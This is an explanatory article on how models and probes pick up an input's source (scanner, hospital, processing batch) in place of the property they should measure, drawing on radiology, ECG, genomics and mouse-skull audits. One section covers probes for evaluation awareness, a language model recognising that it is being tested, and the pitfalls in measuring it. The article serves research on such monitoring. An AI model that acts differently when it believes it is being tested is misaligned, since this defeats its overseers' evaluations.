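# Detecting Whether a Model Represents Where Its Input Came From Instead of What It Should Measure

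## Where an input came from and what a model should read from it

Machine-learning models learn from examples that carry traces of where, why and with what instrument people collected them. When those traces correlate with the correct answer, a model can score well by recognising where an input came from while measuring little of the property its builders care about. This problem occurs in medical imaging, genomics and language-model research.

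Pritha, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift*, examined software that grades liver scarring from MRI. Their 460 examinations came from three scanners, and the share of cases with cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, was 38% on one scanner, 61% on another and 52% on the third. In this dataset, knowing which scanner produced an image therefore helps predict whether the liver in it is cirrhotic.

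The pipeline Pritha and colleagues used also contained a bug. For some image orientations, the software cropped a box that missed the liver, so nearly all its measurements were zero. This happened in 115 examinations. On two of the scanners, 74 of the 93 affected cases had cirrhosis, while on the third, none of the 22 did. A classifier trained on those first two scanners could learn to predict cirrhosis from the zeros instead of from the liver. When the training data included all three scanners, the classifier ranked a cirrhotic patient above a non-cirrhotic one in about 73% of pairs from the third scanner. When it included only the other two, the figure fell to 17%, far below the 50% expected by chance. Fixing the bug lowered the three-scanner figure from 73% to 57%, so part of the original score had come from the error.

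### Terms and notation

The input, *x*, may be a scan, a heart trace or a prompt. The **construct**, *y*, is the property that a model or probe should read from the input, such as disease. The **provenance** or **source**, *u*, is where the input came from and how it was produced, including the hospital, device, study or dataset. The model computes a **representation**, *h*, from *x*. This is a vector of internal numbers, also called an "embedding" or "activations". A **probe** is a simple classifier, often a direction in the space of these vectors, that researchers fit to *h* to read a property from it. *PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same letters in its audit of models for brain and heart recordings.

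The usual score for a classifier or probe is the **AUROC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often shortened to AUC. It has a simple reading in terms of pairs. Draw one positive and one negative case at random, and let *s*₊ and *s*₋ be the scores the classifier gives them. Then

AUROC = P(*s*₊ > *s*₋) + ½ P(*s*₊ = *s*₋).

A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, chance gives 0.5, and anything well below 0.5 means the ranking is backwards. The liver classifier's 73% and 17% are AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.17.

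Whether provenance can stand in for the construct depends on the joint distribution *p*(*y*, *u*), the share of collected examples with each combination of label and source. If *p*(*y*, *u*) = *p*(*y*)*p*(*u*), label and source are independent, and knowing the scanner doesn't help predict the disease. If they vary together, a good score could come from detecting either the disease or the scanner, which is called **confounding**.

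### How recognising the source earns a score

PTB-XL, a public collection of electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), contains two devices at one site with very different patients. Mussabayeva and colleagues report that 82% of the recordings from one device are normal, against 29% from the other. With 100 recordings from each, to keep the arithmetic easy, the joint distribution looks like this:

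| | Normal | Abnormal |
|---|---|---|
| Device 1 | 82 | 18 |
| Device 2 | 29 | 71 |

The rule "device 1 means normal, device 2 means abnormal" uses nothing from the heartbeat itself, yet it gets 82 + 71 = 153 of 200 recordings right, or 76.5%. Always answering "normal" would get 55.5%. The rule's AUROC is about 0.77.

The rule is accurate only while each device keeps the mix of patients shown in the table. If the clinic reverses its habits and sends the healthier patients to device 2, in the same proportions, the rule gets 47 of 200 right. If both devices serve the same mix of patients, it gets half right. Comparing patients on the same device also exposes the flaw. The rule gives everyone in one row of the table the same answer, so every pair ties and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Pritha and colleagues based their main measure on this idea. It counts only pairs of patients from the same scanner,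 so telling the scanners apart doesn't raise a model's score.

Real collections can be more lopsided than the ECG example. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* that sorting chest radiographs from two hospital systems by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The extreme case is **source-nested labels**, which each occur in only one or a few sources. The term comes from *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (Schuler and Schuler, 2026), which describes the pattern in pooled scans of mouse skulls.

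Early models for detecting COVID-19 were often trained on positive radiographs from one source and negative ones from another, so a model could score perfectly by recognising the source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, followed this practice, taking positive radiographs from an online collection of published figures and negative ones from a single American hospital. Their models lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from elsewhere. Swapping the small markers that show left and right between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size did.

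### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) groups many such failures under the name **shortcut learning**. The paper describes a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions. For input sources, a shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but stops predicting it when the data is collected differently.

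In their toy example, a small network learns to classify pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear in the top right or bottom left corner, and moons in the other two. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. Testing on new pictures with the same layout can't show which rule the network learned, because all of them still work. When the experimenters moved the objects around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned position. Randomly splitting a dataset into training and test sets has the same problem, because both sets follow the same *p*(*y*, *u*).

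Testing on data from another source helps, but a model that does well there may still rely on features it should ignore. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could detect a patient's sex and the angle of the X-ray about as well in outside data as in data from the training source. If sex correlates with the diagnosis in both datasets, a model that uses it will pass the outside test. To expose reliance on a feature, a tester has to change the conditions that make that feature predictive.

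### Three separate questions

Discussions of this problem often run together three questions that need different evidence:

1. **Association.** Does the source predict the label in the collected data? This concerns *p*(*y*, *u*) alone, and an auditor can answer it before anyone trains a model.
2. **Decodability.** Does the representation encode the source? This concerns *h* and *u*, and the evidence is how well a probe recovers *u* from *h*.
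3. **Reliance.** Do the model's decisions depend on the source? The evidence is what happens to the decisions when someone changes *u*, or changes its association with *y*.

Even when an input's source is associated with its label, the source can be decoded from a model's representation only if the representation contains some trace of it. Schuler and Schuler removed that trace from a feature by rescaling skull size within each study and mouse strain. The resulting number could not identify the study, however strongly study and label were associated in the pooled data.

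A probe can decode an input's source from a model's activations even if the model's decision doesn't rely on the source. Suppose the decision depends only on a weighted sum *w*·*h* of the activations *h*, and changing the source shifts *h* along some direction *v*. A probe that points along *v* can recover the source perfectly, but if *w*·*v* = 0, the shift doesn't change the decision.

Mussabayeva and colleagues used the same representations to train one classifier that relied on the source of its input and one that did not. They computed each recording of brain activity under three electrode references, which are the baselines for measuring voltage. A probe on one encoder's representations identified the reference with 93% accuracy, where chance is 33%. They then fitted two diagnostic classifiers to these representations, the first on data in which a particular reference tended to accompany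 an abnormal diagnosis and the second on data without that association. When they reversed the association in held-out recordings, the first classifier's AUROC fell from 0.828 to 0.599, while the second's stayed at 0.768. This shows that the reference can be decodable from a representation without a classifier relying on it. However, the researchers created the association themselves, so the experiment does not indicate how often this happens in practice.

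The liver audit supports the same conclusion, though it was less controlled. Every representation that Pritha and colleagues tested encoded the scanner, with AUROCs from 0.857 to 0.998. Across 13 representations, the strength of that signal did not reliably predict performance on a scanner absent from training (rank correlation −0.37, *p* = 0.21), but a moderate relation could easily go undetected in a sample this small. Performance on a new scanner is also an indirect measure of how much a model relies on scanner information, since a model can fail there for other reasons, such as poorer images.

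Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, studied race and sex rather than hospitals and wrote that it remained unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. The danger is smaller when an input's source is only weakly associated with the diagnosis. Mussabayeva and colleagues found no measurable reliance on the device for a pair of ECG devices with almost no link to the diagnosis (an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no link).

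### What a source carries with it

Often *u* is a mix of signals rather than only a nuisance to remove. Schuler and Schuler distinguish four kinds of signal that a model can exploit in pooled data, and only technical acquisition is a pure artefact.

**Technical acquisition** covers the scanner, the protocol, the processing software and the operator. Its effect is easy to isolate in digital pathology, because a laboratory can scan the same piece of tissue on several machines. If a model's output differs between those scans, the change does not reflect a difference in the patient. *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive* (Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues, 2025) compared models on such multi-scanner data and found that scanner bias persisted even in large pretrained ones.

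**Study design** is how a source chose its samples and labels. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) gives skin cancer as an example. Doctors biopsy a lesion only when it looks suspicious, so a dataset with biopsy labels misrepresents moles in general. Centres may also grade the same image on different scales, in which case the meaning of *y* changes with *u*.

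**The background of the population** includes age, sex and ancestry, or strain in mice. These are real facts about the body, but they aren't what the label describes. They can also be hard to see. According to *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, deep networks detect a patient's race from chest X-rays with high accuracy, while predicting race from body-mass index alone gives an AUROC of only 0.55.

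The remaining kind of difference is in **the target itself**. One hospital may treat sicker patients than another, and Castro and colleagues add that the same disease can take different physical forms in different populations. A model that separates the two hospitals by looking at diseased tissue is using what it is supposed to measure.

A single label such as "device" can cover most of this list. In the ECG collection, the device also varies with the recording era, the clinic's workflow and the mix of patients. To check how much that matters, Mussabayeva and colleagues fitted a classifier to age, sex and recording year, with no heart signal. When they reversed the association between device and diagnosis, this classifier lost 0.061 more AUROC than its control, while a classifier on top of ECGFounder, a large pretrained heart model, lost 0.023 more than its control. Much of what looks like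 a hardware effect is therefore an effect of who came to the clinic and when. Variation between sites may carry clinical meaning, which is why *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), a review, warns against making representations completely insensitive to their source.

### Test versus deployment

Researchers fit probes to language models to look for **evaluation awareness**, a model's recognition that someone is testing it rather than using it in earnest. Whether a prompt comes from a test or from real use is part of its provenance, but here it is also the construct. So *y* becomes "test or deployment", and the nuisance *u* shrinks to the rest of the prompt's origin, which is the dataset with its template, question format, typical length and common topics.

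A benchmark consists of test prompts and a log of user conversations consists of deployment prompts, so each dataset normally supplies only one label, as in the COVID-19 collections. By contrast, each liver scanner had patients with and without cirrhosis, which made comparisons within a scanner possible. With prompts, somebody has to write the missing combinations of label and style, such as test questions in the style of casual chat and real requests laid out like an exam.

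Format is also legitimate evidence. Lettered answer options are more common in exams than in ordinary requests, and a model that infers a test from them may be reasoning well. A probe for evaluation awareness should detect that inference rather than just the letters. However, the labels usually record where a prompt came from, not whether the model recognises it as a test. A benchmark question that looks like an everyday request is labelled "test" even if the model does not recognise it as one. A probe could therefore sort prompts by origin without error and still fail to detect whether the model recognises a test.

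## The batch-effect model from genomics

Gene-expression researchers ran into the same problem in the 2000s. A gene's expression is how active it is in a sample. Microarrays are chips that measure the expression of thousands of genes at once. Most machines could process fewer than two dozen samples per run, so large studies took many days and often involved several laboratories. Samples from the same run tended to share quirks unrelated to biology.

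A **batch effect** is a systematic difference between groups of measurements that comes from how they were produced. According to *Revisiting batch effect correction*, the same blood can yield substantially different molecular data when analysed in two batches. Researchers usually identify a batch by its processing date, laboratory or measurement platform. These records are mostly proxies for unrecorded causes, such as room temperature, ozone in the air or reagent quality.

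### A population difference that coincided with processing date

In 2007 Spielman and colleagues compared gene expression in cell lines from people of European ancestry and people of Chinese or Japanese ancestry. They reported that about 26% of genes were expressed differently in the two groups. Akey, Biswas and colleagues reanalysed the data in *On the design and analysis of gene expression studies in human populations* (2007) and found reason to doubt the result.

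The 26% figure included only genes that passed a strict significance threshold. Akey and colleagues instead used the whole distribution of *p*-values. If no gene differed, the *p*-values would spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the surplus of small ones gives a lower-bound estimate of the share of genes that differ. That estimate was 78%, which seemed implausibly high because their earlier comparison of people with European and African ancestry had given about 17%. The larger sample explained only part of the gap, since the average estimate was still 43% when they reduced the sample to eight people per group, as in their earlier study.

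They then read the processing dates from the data files. The laboratory had processed most of the European-ancestry samples in 2003 and 2004, and all of the Asian-ancestry samples in 2005 and 2006. Repeating the analysis with the year included gave these estimates:

| Comparison | Share of genes that differ |
|---|---|
| European against Asian ancestry | 78% |
| Between processing years, all samples | 94% |
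| European against Asian ancestry, adjusting for year | 0% |
| Between processing years, European ancestry only | 79% |

The comparison within the European-ancestry group is the best evidence of a batch effect. Everyone in it belongs to the same population, so a difference between populations can't explain why 79% of genes changed from year to year.

Year and population coincided almost completely, so the adjustment that produced the 0% had hardly any same-year comparisons between populations to use. It would have removed a real population difference along with a false one. Akey and colleagues therefore concluded only that nobody could attribute the differences specifically to biology, not that every reported difference was an artefact.

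In a reply printed with the letter, Spielman and Cheung conceded that batch and population were completely confounded and that the randomisation their paper described had not happened. They still defended their findings, citing another group's published study that they said confirmed them. They also argued that, for the genes under the clearest genetic control, differences in the frequency of specific DNA variants largely explained the differences in expression. The confounding affects this argument too, because a variant that was more common in one population was also more common in one set of processing years in this dataset, so its correlation with expression could come from the batch. A separate study is better evidence, provided that its batches don't correlate with ancestry.

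### The location-and-scale model

Statisticians usually describe batch effects with a model in which each batch shifts a measurement and changes its spread. Zhang, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Alternative empirical Bayes models for adjusting for batch effects in genomic studies*, write it as follows for gene *g* in sample *j* of batch *i*:

*Y*ᵢⱼ₉ = *α*₉ + *X*ᵢⱼ*β*₉ + *γ*ᵢ₉ + *δ*ᵢ₉*ε*ᵢⱼ₉

(The subscript ₉ stands for the gene *g*.) This is the model behind ComBat, a widely used method for correcting batch effects. To apply it to a neural network, replace the gene with one coordinate *k* of the representation *h*, the batch with the source *u*, and the condition with the construct *y*:

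*h*[*k*] = *α*[*k*] + *β*[*k*]·*y* + *γ*[*u*, *k*] + *δ*[*u*, *k*]·*ε*[*k*]

| Term | For a gene | For a coordinate of a representation |
|---|---|---|
| *α* | The gene's overall level | The coordinate's baseline value |
| *β* × condition | The change that goes with a disease or treatment | The change that goes with the construct, such as a diseased liver |
| *γ* | The amount a batch adds to every sample | The amount a source, such as one scanner, adds for every input |
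| *δ* × *ε* | Random variation, which some batches stretch and others shrink | Variation among inputs with the same label and source, wider for some sources than others |

An analyst can estimate only the differences between batches, so they can set *γ* to zero for one batch and measure the others against it. The model also assumes that a batch shifts healthy and diseased samples by the same amount.

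The batch shift *γ* may include more than technical effects. *How causal perspectives can inform neuroscience data analysis* (2025) defines the batch effect as the causal path from batch to measurement, and warns that other paths can also connect the two. If a person's sex influences both which study they join and what their brain scan looks like, scans will differ between studies even when the scanners are identical. An analyst can include sex and age in *X* alongside the condition, but the effect of any such variable they leave out will end up partly in *γ*, so the estimated "scanner effect" may include differences between patients.

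### One effect in three designs

Suppose that disease raises a coordinate by 2 and that source 2 raises it by 3 relative to source 1. The baseline is 10. Leaving out the noise for now, the four possible averages are:

| | Source 1 | Source 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 10 | 13 |
| Diseased | 12 | 15 |

An experimenter collects 12 healthy and 12 diseased cases, with 12 cases from each of two sources. Only the number of healthy and diseased cases within each source varies.

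In the balanced design, each source supplies six healthy and six diseased cases. The healthy average is (10 + 13)/2 = 11.5 and the diseased average is (12 + 15)/2 = 13.5. The difference is 2, the true effect of disease. Source 2 raises both averages equally, so its shift cancels.

When source and disease **partly overlap**, source 1 might supply nine healthy and three diseased cases, and source 2 the reverse. The healthy average is then (9 × 10 + 3 × 13)/12 = 10.75, and the diseased average is (3 × 12 + 9 × 15)/12 = 14.25. Their difference of 3.5 overstates the effect, because most of the diseased cases come from the source with the higher readings. Comparing cases within each source still gives the right answer, 12 − 10 = 2 and 15 − 13 = 2. Subtracting each source's overall average, a simple and common correction, gives only 1.5, because those averages include some of the disease effect.

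**Identical.** All the healthy cases come from source 1 and all the diseased cases from source 2. The averages are 10 and 15, and neither source has a second group to compare. The analyst knows only that

*β* + *γ* = 5.

A disease effect of 2 and a source shift of 3 fit this perfectly. So do 5 and 0, 0 and 5, and −1 and 6. In general, adding any number *c* to *β* and subtracting it from *γ* leaves the model's prediction for every case unchanged. Even with noise, the probability of any given dataset is the same under all of these pairs. Statisticians say that *β* is **not identifiable**.

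Collecting more cases in the same way would give a more precise estimate of the total of 5 but wouldn't show how much of it comes from the disease and how much from the source. Measuring more genes or coordinates doesn't help, because each one adds its own disease effect and source shift. A statistical method can still return a single answer if it assumes, for example, that source shifts are usually small. But that assumption then determines the split, and it can't be tested with the data.

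Measuring the same sample at both sources can separate the source effect from the disease effect. If a healthy sample measures 10 at one source and 13 at the other, the source shift is 3, which leaves 2 for the disease. Sankaran (2025), in *Managing Batch Effects in Biological Data*, recommends such repeated measurements, along with control samples known to lack the signal of interest.

### What partial overlap costs

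Between balance and complete confounding, the effect is recoverable but the data contain less information about it. Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015), in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences*, give a formula for this loss. If a source contributes *n*₀ healthy and *n*₁ diseased cases, its effective sample size is

*ν* = 1 / (1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁),

and the total is the sum over sources. With equal noise variance *σ*² everywhere, the variance of the estimated disease effect is *σ*² divided by that total. In the example, the total is 6 for the balanced design and 4.5 for the overlapping one. It is 0 for the identical design, because a source with only one group contributes nothing. The same 24 cases can therefore provide full information, three quarters of it or none.

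An analyst who corrects the data before testing it can easily miss this loss. A standard test on the corrected values would treat the overlapping design as if its effective size were 6, and so overstate confidence in the result. For example, Nygaard and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of Copaxone, a multiple sclerosis drug, with a generic version, in which several batches contained only one of the two drugs. Correcting with ComBat and then testing gave 2,011 genes that differed between the drugs, while including the batch in the test itself gave 11. Their reanalysis did not exactly reproduce the original study's data processing, and the original team has since reported that the drugs still differ under other methods suited to unbalanced data.

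Batch correction can also create a false difference between conditions. *Nature* retracted a cancer-microbiome paper in 2024, and Sankaran attributes its false findings to a batch-correction method. In a simulation by Gerry Tonkin-Hill, the method worked when each condition was equally common in every batch but introduced an artificial difference when it was not. Sankaran acknowledges that the simulation was quite unrealistic, but hospitals specialise in particular cancers, so real data can have the same imbalance.

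### When nobody recorded the batches

All of this assumes that the analyst knows which batch each sample came from. **Surrogate variable analysis** (SVA), which Leek and Storey (2007) introduced in *Capturing Heterogeneity in Gene Expression Studies by Surrogate Variable Analysis*, is for cases where the records are missing or incomplete. A bad reagent or a warm room affects many genes at once. It therefore produces a shared pattern across samples, which independent noise in each gene would not. SVA estimates these patterns and adds them to the model in place of the unknown batch. It works in four steps:

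1. **Subtract the known condition and look for leftover patterns.** Fit each gene's expression to the condition, such as healthy or diseased, and keep the residuals. Singular value decomposition then splits the table of residuals into uncorrelated patterns across samples and measures how much variation each explains. To see how much would arise by chance, shuffle each gene's residuals separately, which destroys any pattern the genes share, and repeat the calculation many times. Keep the patterns that explain more than chance would.
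2. **Find the genes involved.** For each pattern, test which genes follow it.
3. **Rebuild the pattern from the original data.** Return to those genes' expression values before the subtraction and decompose them again. The resulting pattern that correlates best with the leftover one becomes the surrogate variable.
4. **Add it to the model.** Include each surrogate variable as if it were a recorded batch, with a separate coefficient for every gene.

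Rebuilding the pattern matters because a real batch is often correlated with the condition, while residuals are uncorrelated with it by construction. In the overlapping example, subtracting the two group averages leaves healthy cases at −0.75 in source 1 and +2.25 in source 2, and diseased cases at −2.25 and +0.75. The sources are still distinguishable, but the pattern is distorted because each source now has different values for healthy and diseased cases. Rebuilding it from the original values lets the surrogate variable correlate with disease, as the true source does.

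Leek and Storey tested surrogate variable analysis (SVA) on 1,000 simulated studies, each with 1,000 genes, 20 samples and one hidden factor. The estimated surrogate variable had an average correlation of 0.95 with the hidden factor. When they made the hidden factor correlate with the disease, at 0.50 on average, the surrogate variable's correlation with the factor still averaged 0.94 but varied more between studies. SVA can therefore recover a hidden factor despite considerable confounding with the disease.

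SVA can't correct for complete confounding. In the identical design, subtracting the group averages of 10 and 15 removes the source shift along with the disease effect. SVA would then find no batch to correct, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the data were clean. *Surrogate variable analysis* (2007), a doctoral thesis on the method, also discusses cases where surrogate variables can't be estimated.

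The opposite danger is that SVA removes something the researcher wanted to keep. It looks for any widespread pattern that the known condition fails to explain, and cannot distinguish patterns caused by a reagent from those caused by a biological process. In kidney samples from 133 patients, Leek and Storey found that the main surrogate variable had a correlation of 0.86 with whether the tissue came from the kidney's outer or inner layer. Removing this variation was useful in a study of ageing, where tissue type was a nuisance, but would have been harmful in a study of kidney anatomy that had not recorded the layer. *Blind estimation and correction of microarray batch effect* lists the removal of unknown but important biological differences among the method's disadvantages.

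Leek and Storey also tried a simpler, riskier method that took the main patterns from the full data without first subtracting the effect of the disease. Those patterns mixed the hidden factor with the disease, and adjusting for them sometimes produced more bias than not adjusting.

For language models, the danger is greatest when the label "test" covers both prompts that the model recognises as tests and prompts that it does not. After subtracting the label's average effect, the residuals still contain the variation in recognition among test prompts. If that variation appears across many coordinates, SVA will treat it as an unrecorded batch and remove the property that the researchers wanted to measure.

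### Where the analogy holds and where it strains

The identifiability argument does not depend on the location-and-scale model, and it applies fully to neural networks. When every healthy input comes from one source and every diseased input from another, two of the four combinations of health status and source are missing. A probe for disease and a probe for source, however complex, can then give identical outputs on all the collected data and differ only on the missing combinations. The method in *Confounder-Aware Feature Correction for Single-Cell Batch Integration* (McCarter, 2026) faces the same limit with gene data from individual cells. It compares cells of the same type across batches, and the problem is ill posed if two batches have no cell type in common.

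The analogy is weaker in explaining how batch effects arise. A microarray measures the same genes whether or not the processing date coincides with disease, but a network learns its features during training, which strengthens whatever reduces its errors. If the source predicts the label in the training data, training can make the network more sensitive to the source, which increases *γ*. In genomics, confounding makes a batch effect hard to separate from the condition but doesn't make the effect larger. The analogy is closer when researchers fit a probe to a trained network, because the network's features are fixed, like the genes on a chip, though the probe can still learn to use the source.

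A single coordinate of a representation also often lacks the meaning that a gene has. We could rotate the representation and undo the rotation in the next layer without changing the network's output. A source shift would still be a shift after the rotation, but noise that the source had stretched along one coordinate would spread over several, so the scale term *δ*, which treats coordinates separately, would no longer describe it.

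A separate shift and scale for each gene doesn't always describe batch effects well, even in gene data. McCarter compared this kind of correction with one that can also mix genes, using a benchmark that measures both how well a method preserves biology and how well it removes batch differences. The gene-by-gene correction scored higher on a mouse pancreas dataset (0.781 versus 0.670), but the mixing correction scored higher on Tabula Sapiens, a collection of human cells from many organs (0.702 versus 0.516).

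Some source signals do not appear in any single coordinate. Suppose two coordinates can each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and they always have the same sign in source 1 and opposite signs in source 2. Each coordinate has an average of 0 and the same spread in both sources, so the location-and-scale model finds no batch effect. A probe that uses a weighted sum of the coordinates can't separate the sources either. But the product of the two coordinates is always +1 for source 1 and −1 for source 2, and a later layer of the network could learn to compute something equivalent. Batch effects in gene data can likewise change how genes vary together, so that two genes that rise together in one batch move in opposite directions in another.

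A source may also change the effect of the construct. A scanner that blurs its images might weaken a network's response to diseased tissue while barely affecting its response to healthy tissue. The difference between diseased and healthy cases would then vary from scanner to scanner, and no single *β* would describe it. For gene data, McCarter argues that if a batch effect really differs between cell types, no correction makes the batches comparable and researchers should not combine them.

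A laboratory may have used up the blood it needs to fill a missing combination of disease and batch, but a researcher can run new inputs through a trained neural network at any time. If those inputs are prompts, however, the researcher must change the format without changing whether the prompt is a test, which is harder than running the same blood sample through a second machine.

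## Checking whether the source alone predicts the label

Checking whether the source alone predicts the label requires only the labels and a record of where each example came from, but it is easy to overlook. Zech and colleagues did not calculate how well the hospital alone predicts pneumonia until after outside reviewers had read their analysis.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Their chest radiographs came from three American hospital systems with very different rates of pneumonia:

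| Hospital system | Radiographs | With pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1.2% |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% |

The AUROC of 0.861 for sorting Mount Sinai and NIH radiographs by hospital follows almost directly from these counts. For a rule with only two scores, the AUROC is the average of the share of positives that get the high score and the share of negatives that get the low one. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, and the NIH supplied 79.9% of the radiographs without pneumonia. The average is 0.857, and the published figure differs slightly because it covers only the test images.

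A network could use this rule only if it could tell the hospitals apart. Zech and colleagues trained a network to do so, and it correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH test images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. Metal markers that technicians place beside the patient were a strong clue, but cropping them out probably wouldn't have hidden the source. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 each pointed to the NIH with at least 95% confidence.

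They then trained a network to detect pneumonia in images from both hospitals. On new patients, its AUROC was 0.931 for the two hospitals combined, 0.805 for Mount Sinai alone and 0.733 for NIH alone. AUROC is the share of pairs, each with one patient who has pneumonia and one who doesn't, that the network ranks correctly. The combined score can be higher than both separate scores because the combined set also includes pairs of patients from different hospitals. By a rough calculation from the counts above, these make up about 75% of its pairs, and the network must have ranked about 98% of them correctly to reach 0.931 overall. Ranking patients by hospital alone would also get about 98% of them right.

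On radiographs from Indiana, which the network had never seen, the AUROC was 0.815. The 95% confidence interval is wide (0.745 to 0.885) because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. Networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.725 and 0.756 there, so pooling the data may have helped. But the score on the pooled test set was misleading about performance elsewhere.

To test whether the unequal pneumonia rates were responsible, the researchers built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate at 5% and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. With equal rates, the network scored 0.739 on the two training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals but 0.641 in Indiana. Since only the association between hospital and disease had changed, the difference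 is good evidence that the network learned to use that association.

Recording the hospital may not be enough, because one hospital can contain several sources. At Mount Sinai, a network separated portable scans taken on inpatient wards from those taken in the emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% versus 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

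### A pooled collection of mouse skulls

Schuler and Schuler based a full audit on this kind of check. They used 5,814 CT scans of adult mouse skulls from 23 studies, collected in a public database. They trained one network to distinguish mutant mice from controls and another to identify the altered gene or genetic element from 16 possible labels. Both networks received only the images, and the researchers randomly assigned mice to training and test sets.

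The first network classified 87.2% of 422 test skulls correctly, and the second named the right gene for 84.8% of 132 test mutants. Of the second network's 20 errors, six confused genes in the Sprouty family, and five confused three labels linked to a single regulatory region of DNA. A biologist might conclude that the network had learned how related mutations change the skull.

78% of the controls came from four surveys of natural variation among mouse strains, and those surveys contained no mutants. Schuler and Schuler fitted a classifier that received only the name of the study. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on mutants and on controls, was 0.874, compared with 0.872 for the network.

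The network's errors on controls supported the same conclusion. It misclassified only 4% of the controls from the strain surveys as mutants (7 of 158). Among controls from studies that had also contributed mutants, it misclassified 68% (36 of 53), usually with more than 99% confidence. These errors included every control from the common laboratory strain C57BL/6J. In the training data, mice with that background came almost entirely from studies of mutants, which typically had about four mutants for each control, so a network could have been right most of the time by labeling every mouse with that background a mutant.

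### The six diagnostics

Schuler and Schuler turned their audit into six diagnostics that need only provenance records and a model's predictions. They acknowledge that none is new by itself. The audit starts with the data, then compares the model's performance with what could be achieved from provenance alone, and then examines the model's errors.

It begins with **label–source nesting**. The auditor tabulates labels against sources and calculates how much knowing the source reduces uncertainty about the label. The measure of uncertainty is entropy, in bits:

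*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit and 16 equally common labels have 4 bits. The uncertainty that remains once the source is known is the average entropy within sources, weighted by their size:

*H*(*Y* | *U*) = Σ *p*(*u*) *H*(*Y* | *U* = *u*)

A study with only one gene label contributes 0 bits to this average, because knowing the study determines the label. A study with three equally common labels has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. For the mouse genes, knowing the study reduced the entropy from 3.86 to 1.21 bits, which removed 69% of the uncertainty (1 − 1.21/3.86). *H*(study | gene) was 0, because every gene label came from a single study. Six of the 16 genes were the only label in their study. For the distinction between control and mutant, knowing the study reduced the entropy from 1.00 to 0.41 bits.

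A source can be a useful shortcut even if knowing it reduces the label's entropy only modestly. In the ECG example with 100 recordings per device, knowing the device lowers the entropy of the diagnosis by only 22%, from 0.99 to 0.77 bits. Yet predicting the diagnosis from the device alone is correct for 76.5% of recordings. The auditor should therefore also calculate the best accuracy achievable from the source alone.

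The table shows how finely an evaluation has to divide the data. If strain predicts the gene within a study, for example, comparing mice from the same study isn't enough. But the table describes only the data, so it can't show whether a model uses the association. It also can't show which part of provenance matters, such as the scanner, the study design or the ancestry of the mice.

A **provenance-only baseline** measures how accurately the source alone predicts the label. The auditor trains a classifier on only the recorded provenance and tests it on the same examples as the model. It is one kind of **surface baseline**, a classifier that uses only superficial information such as metadata, word counts or length. For the mouse genes, a classifier that used study, strain, sex, life stage, treatment and zygosity (whether a mouse carries one or two copies of a mutation) reached an accuracy of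 0.720, compared with 0.848 for the network. The 0.720 is a better benchmark for the network than chance, because a classifier can reach it without examining the skulls.

Fields that directly reveal the label don't belong in such a baseline. Zygosity reveals whether a mouse is a mutant, so Schuler and Schuler used only the study when predicting control or mutant. Their baseline doesn't measure how much of the network's accuracy came from provenance. A network that recognised every mutation from the bones would still correctly classify many of the mice that the metadata classifier gets right, so dividing 0.720 by 0.848 doesn't show that provenance produced 85% of the network's performance.

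**Within-source evaluation** compares examples only with others from the same source and, where possible, the same background. The network's AUROC fell from 0.927 to 0.729 on the nine studies that supplied both test controls and test mutants. It was 0.992 on the remaining mice, whose study alone determined the label. The 0.729 isn't a true within-source figure, because most of the pairs in the pooled data compare mice from different studies. Only three studies had more than five test controls, and their separate AUROCs were 0.85, 0.77 and 0.59.

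Within most groups of mice from the same study and strain, the gene network also did better than always guessing the most common gene. The exception was *Isl1* and *Msx1*, which it distinguished no better than chance. This check estimates how much of the network's ability to tell genes apart can't be explained by the recorded provenance. That remainder could come from the mutation or from something unrecorded, such as the scanning session or the litter.

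For predictions with several possible labels, **own-source concentration** measures how much probability a model assigns to labels from the example's own source, and how many of its errors name a label from another source. The gene network put 98.8% of its probability on genes from the correct study, and only two of its 20 errors named a gene from another study. Such errors show that a model doesn't rely perfectly on the source. Their absence is ambiguous, because a model that relied perfectly on the source and one that recognised the mutations perfectly would both make none.

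Discarding uncertain predictions removed the two errors that confused genes from different studies but almost none of the others, because the network was highly confident when it confused two genes from the same study.

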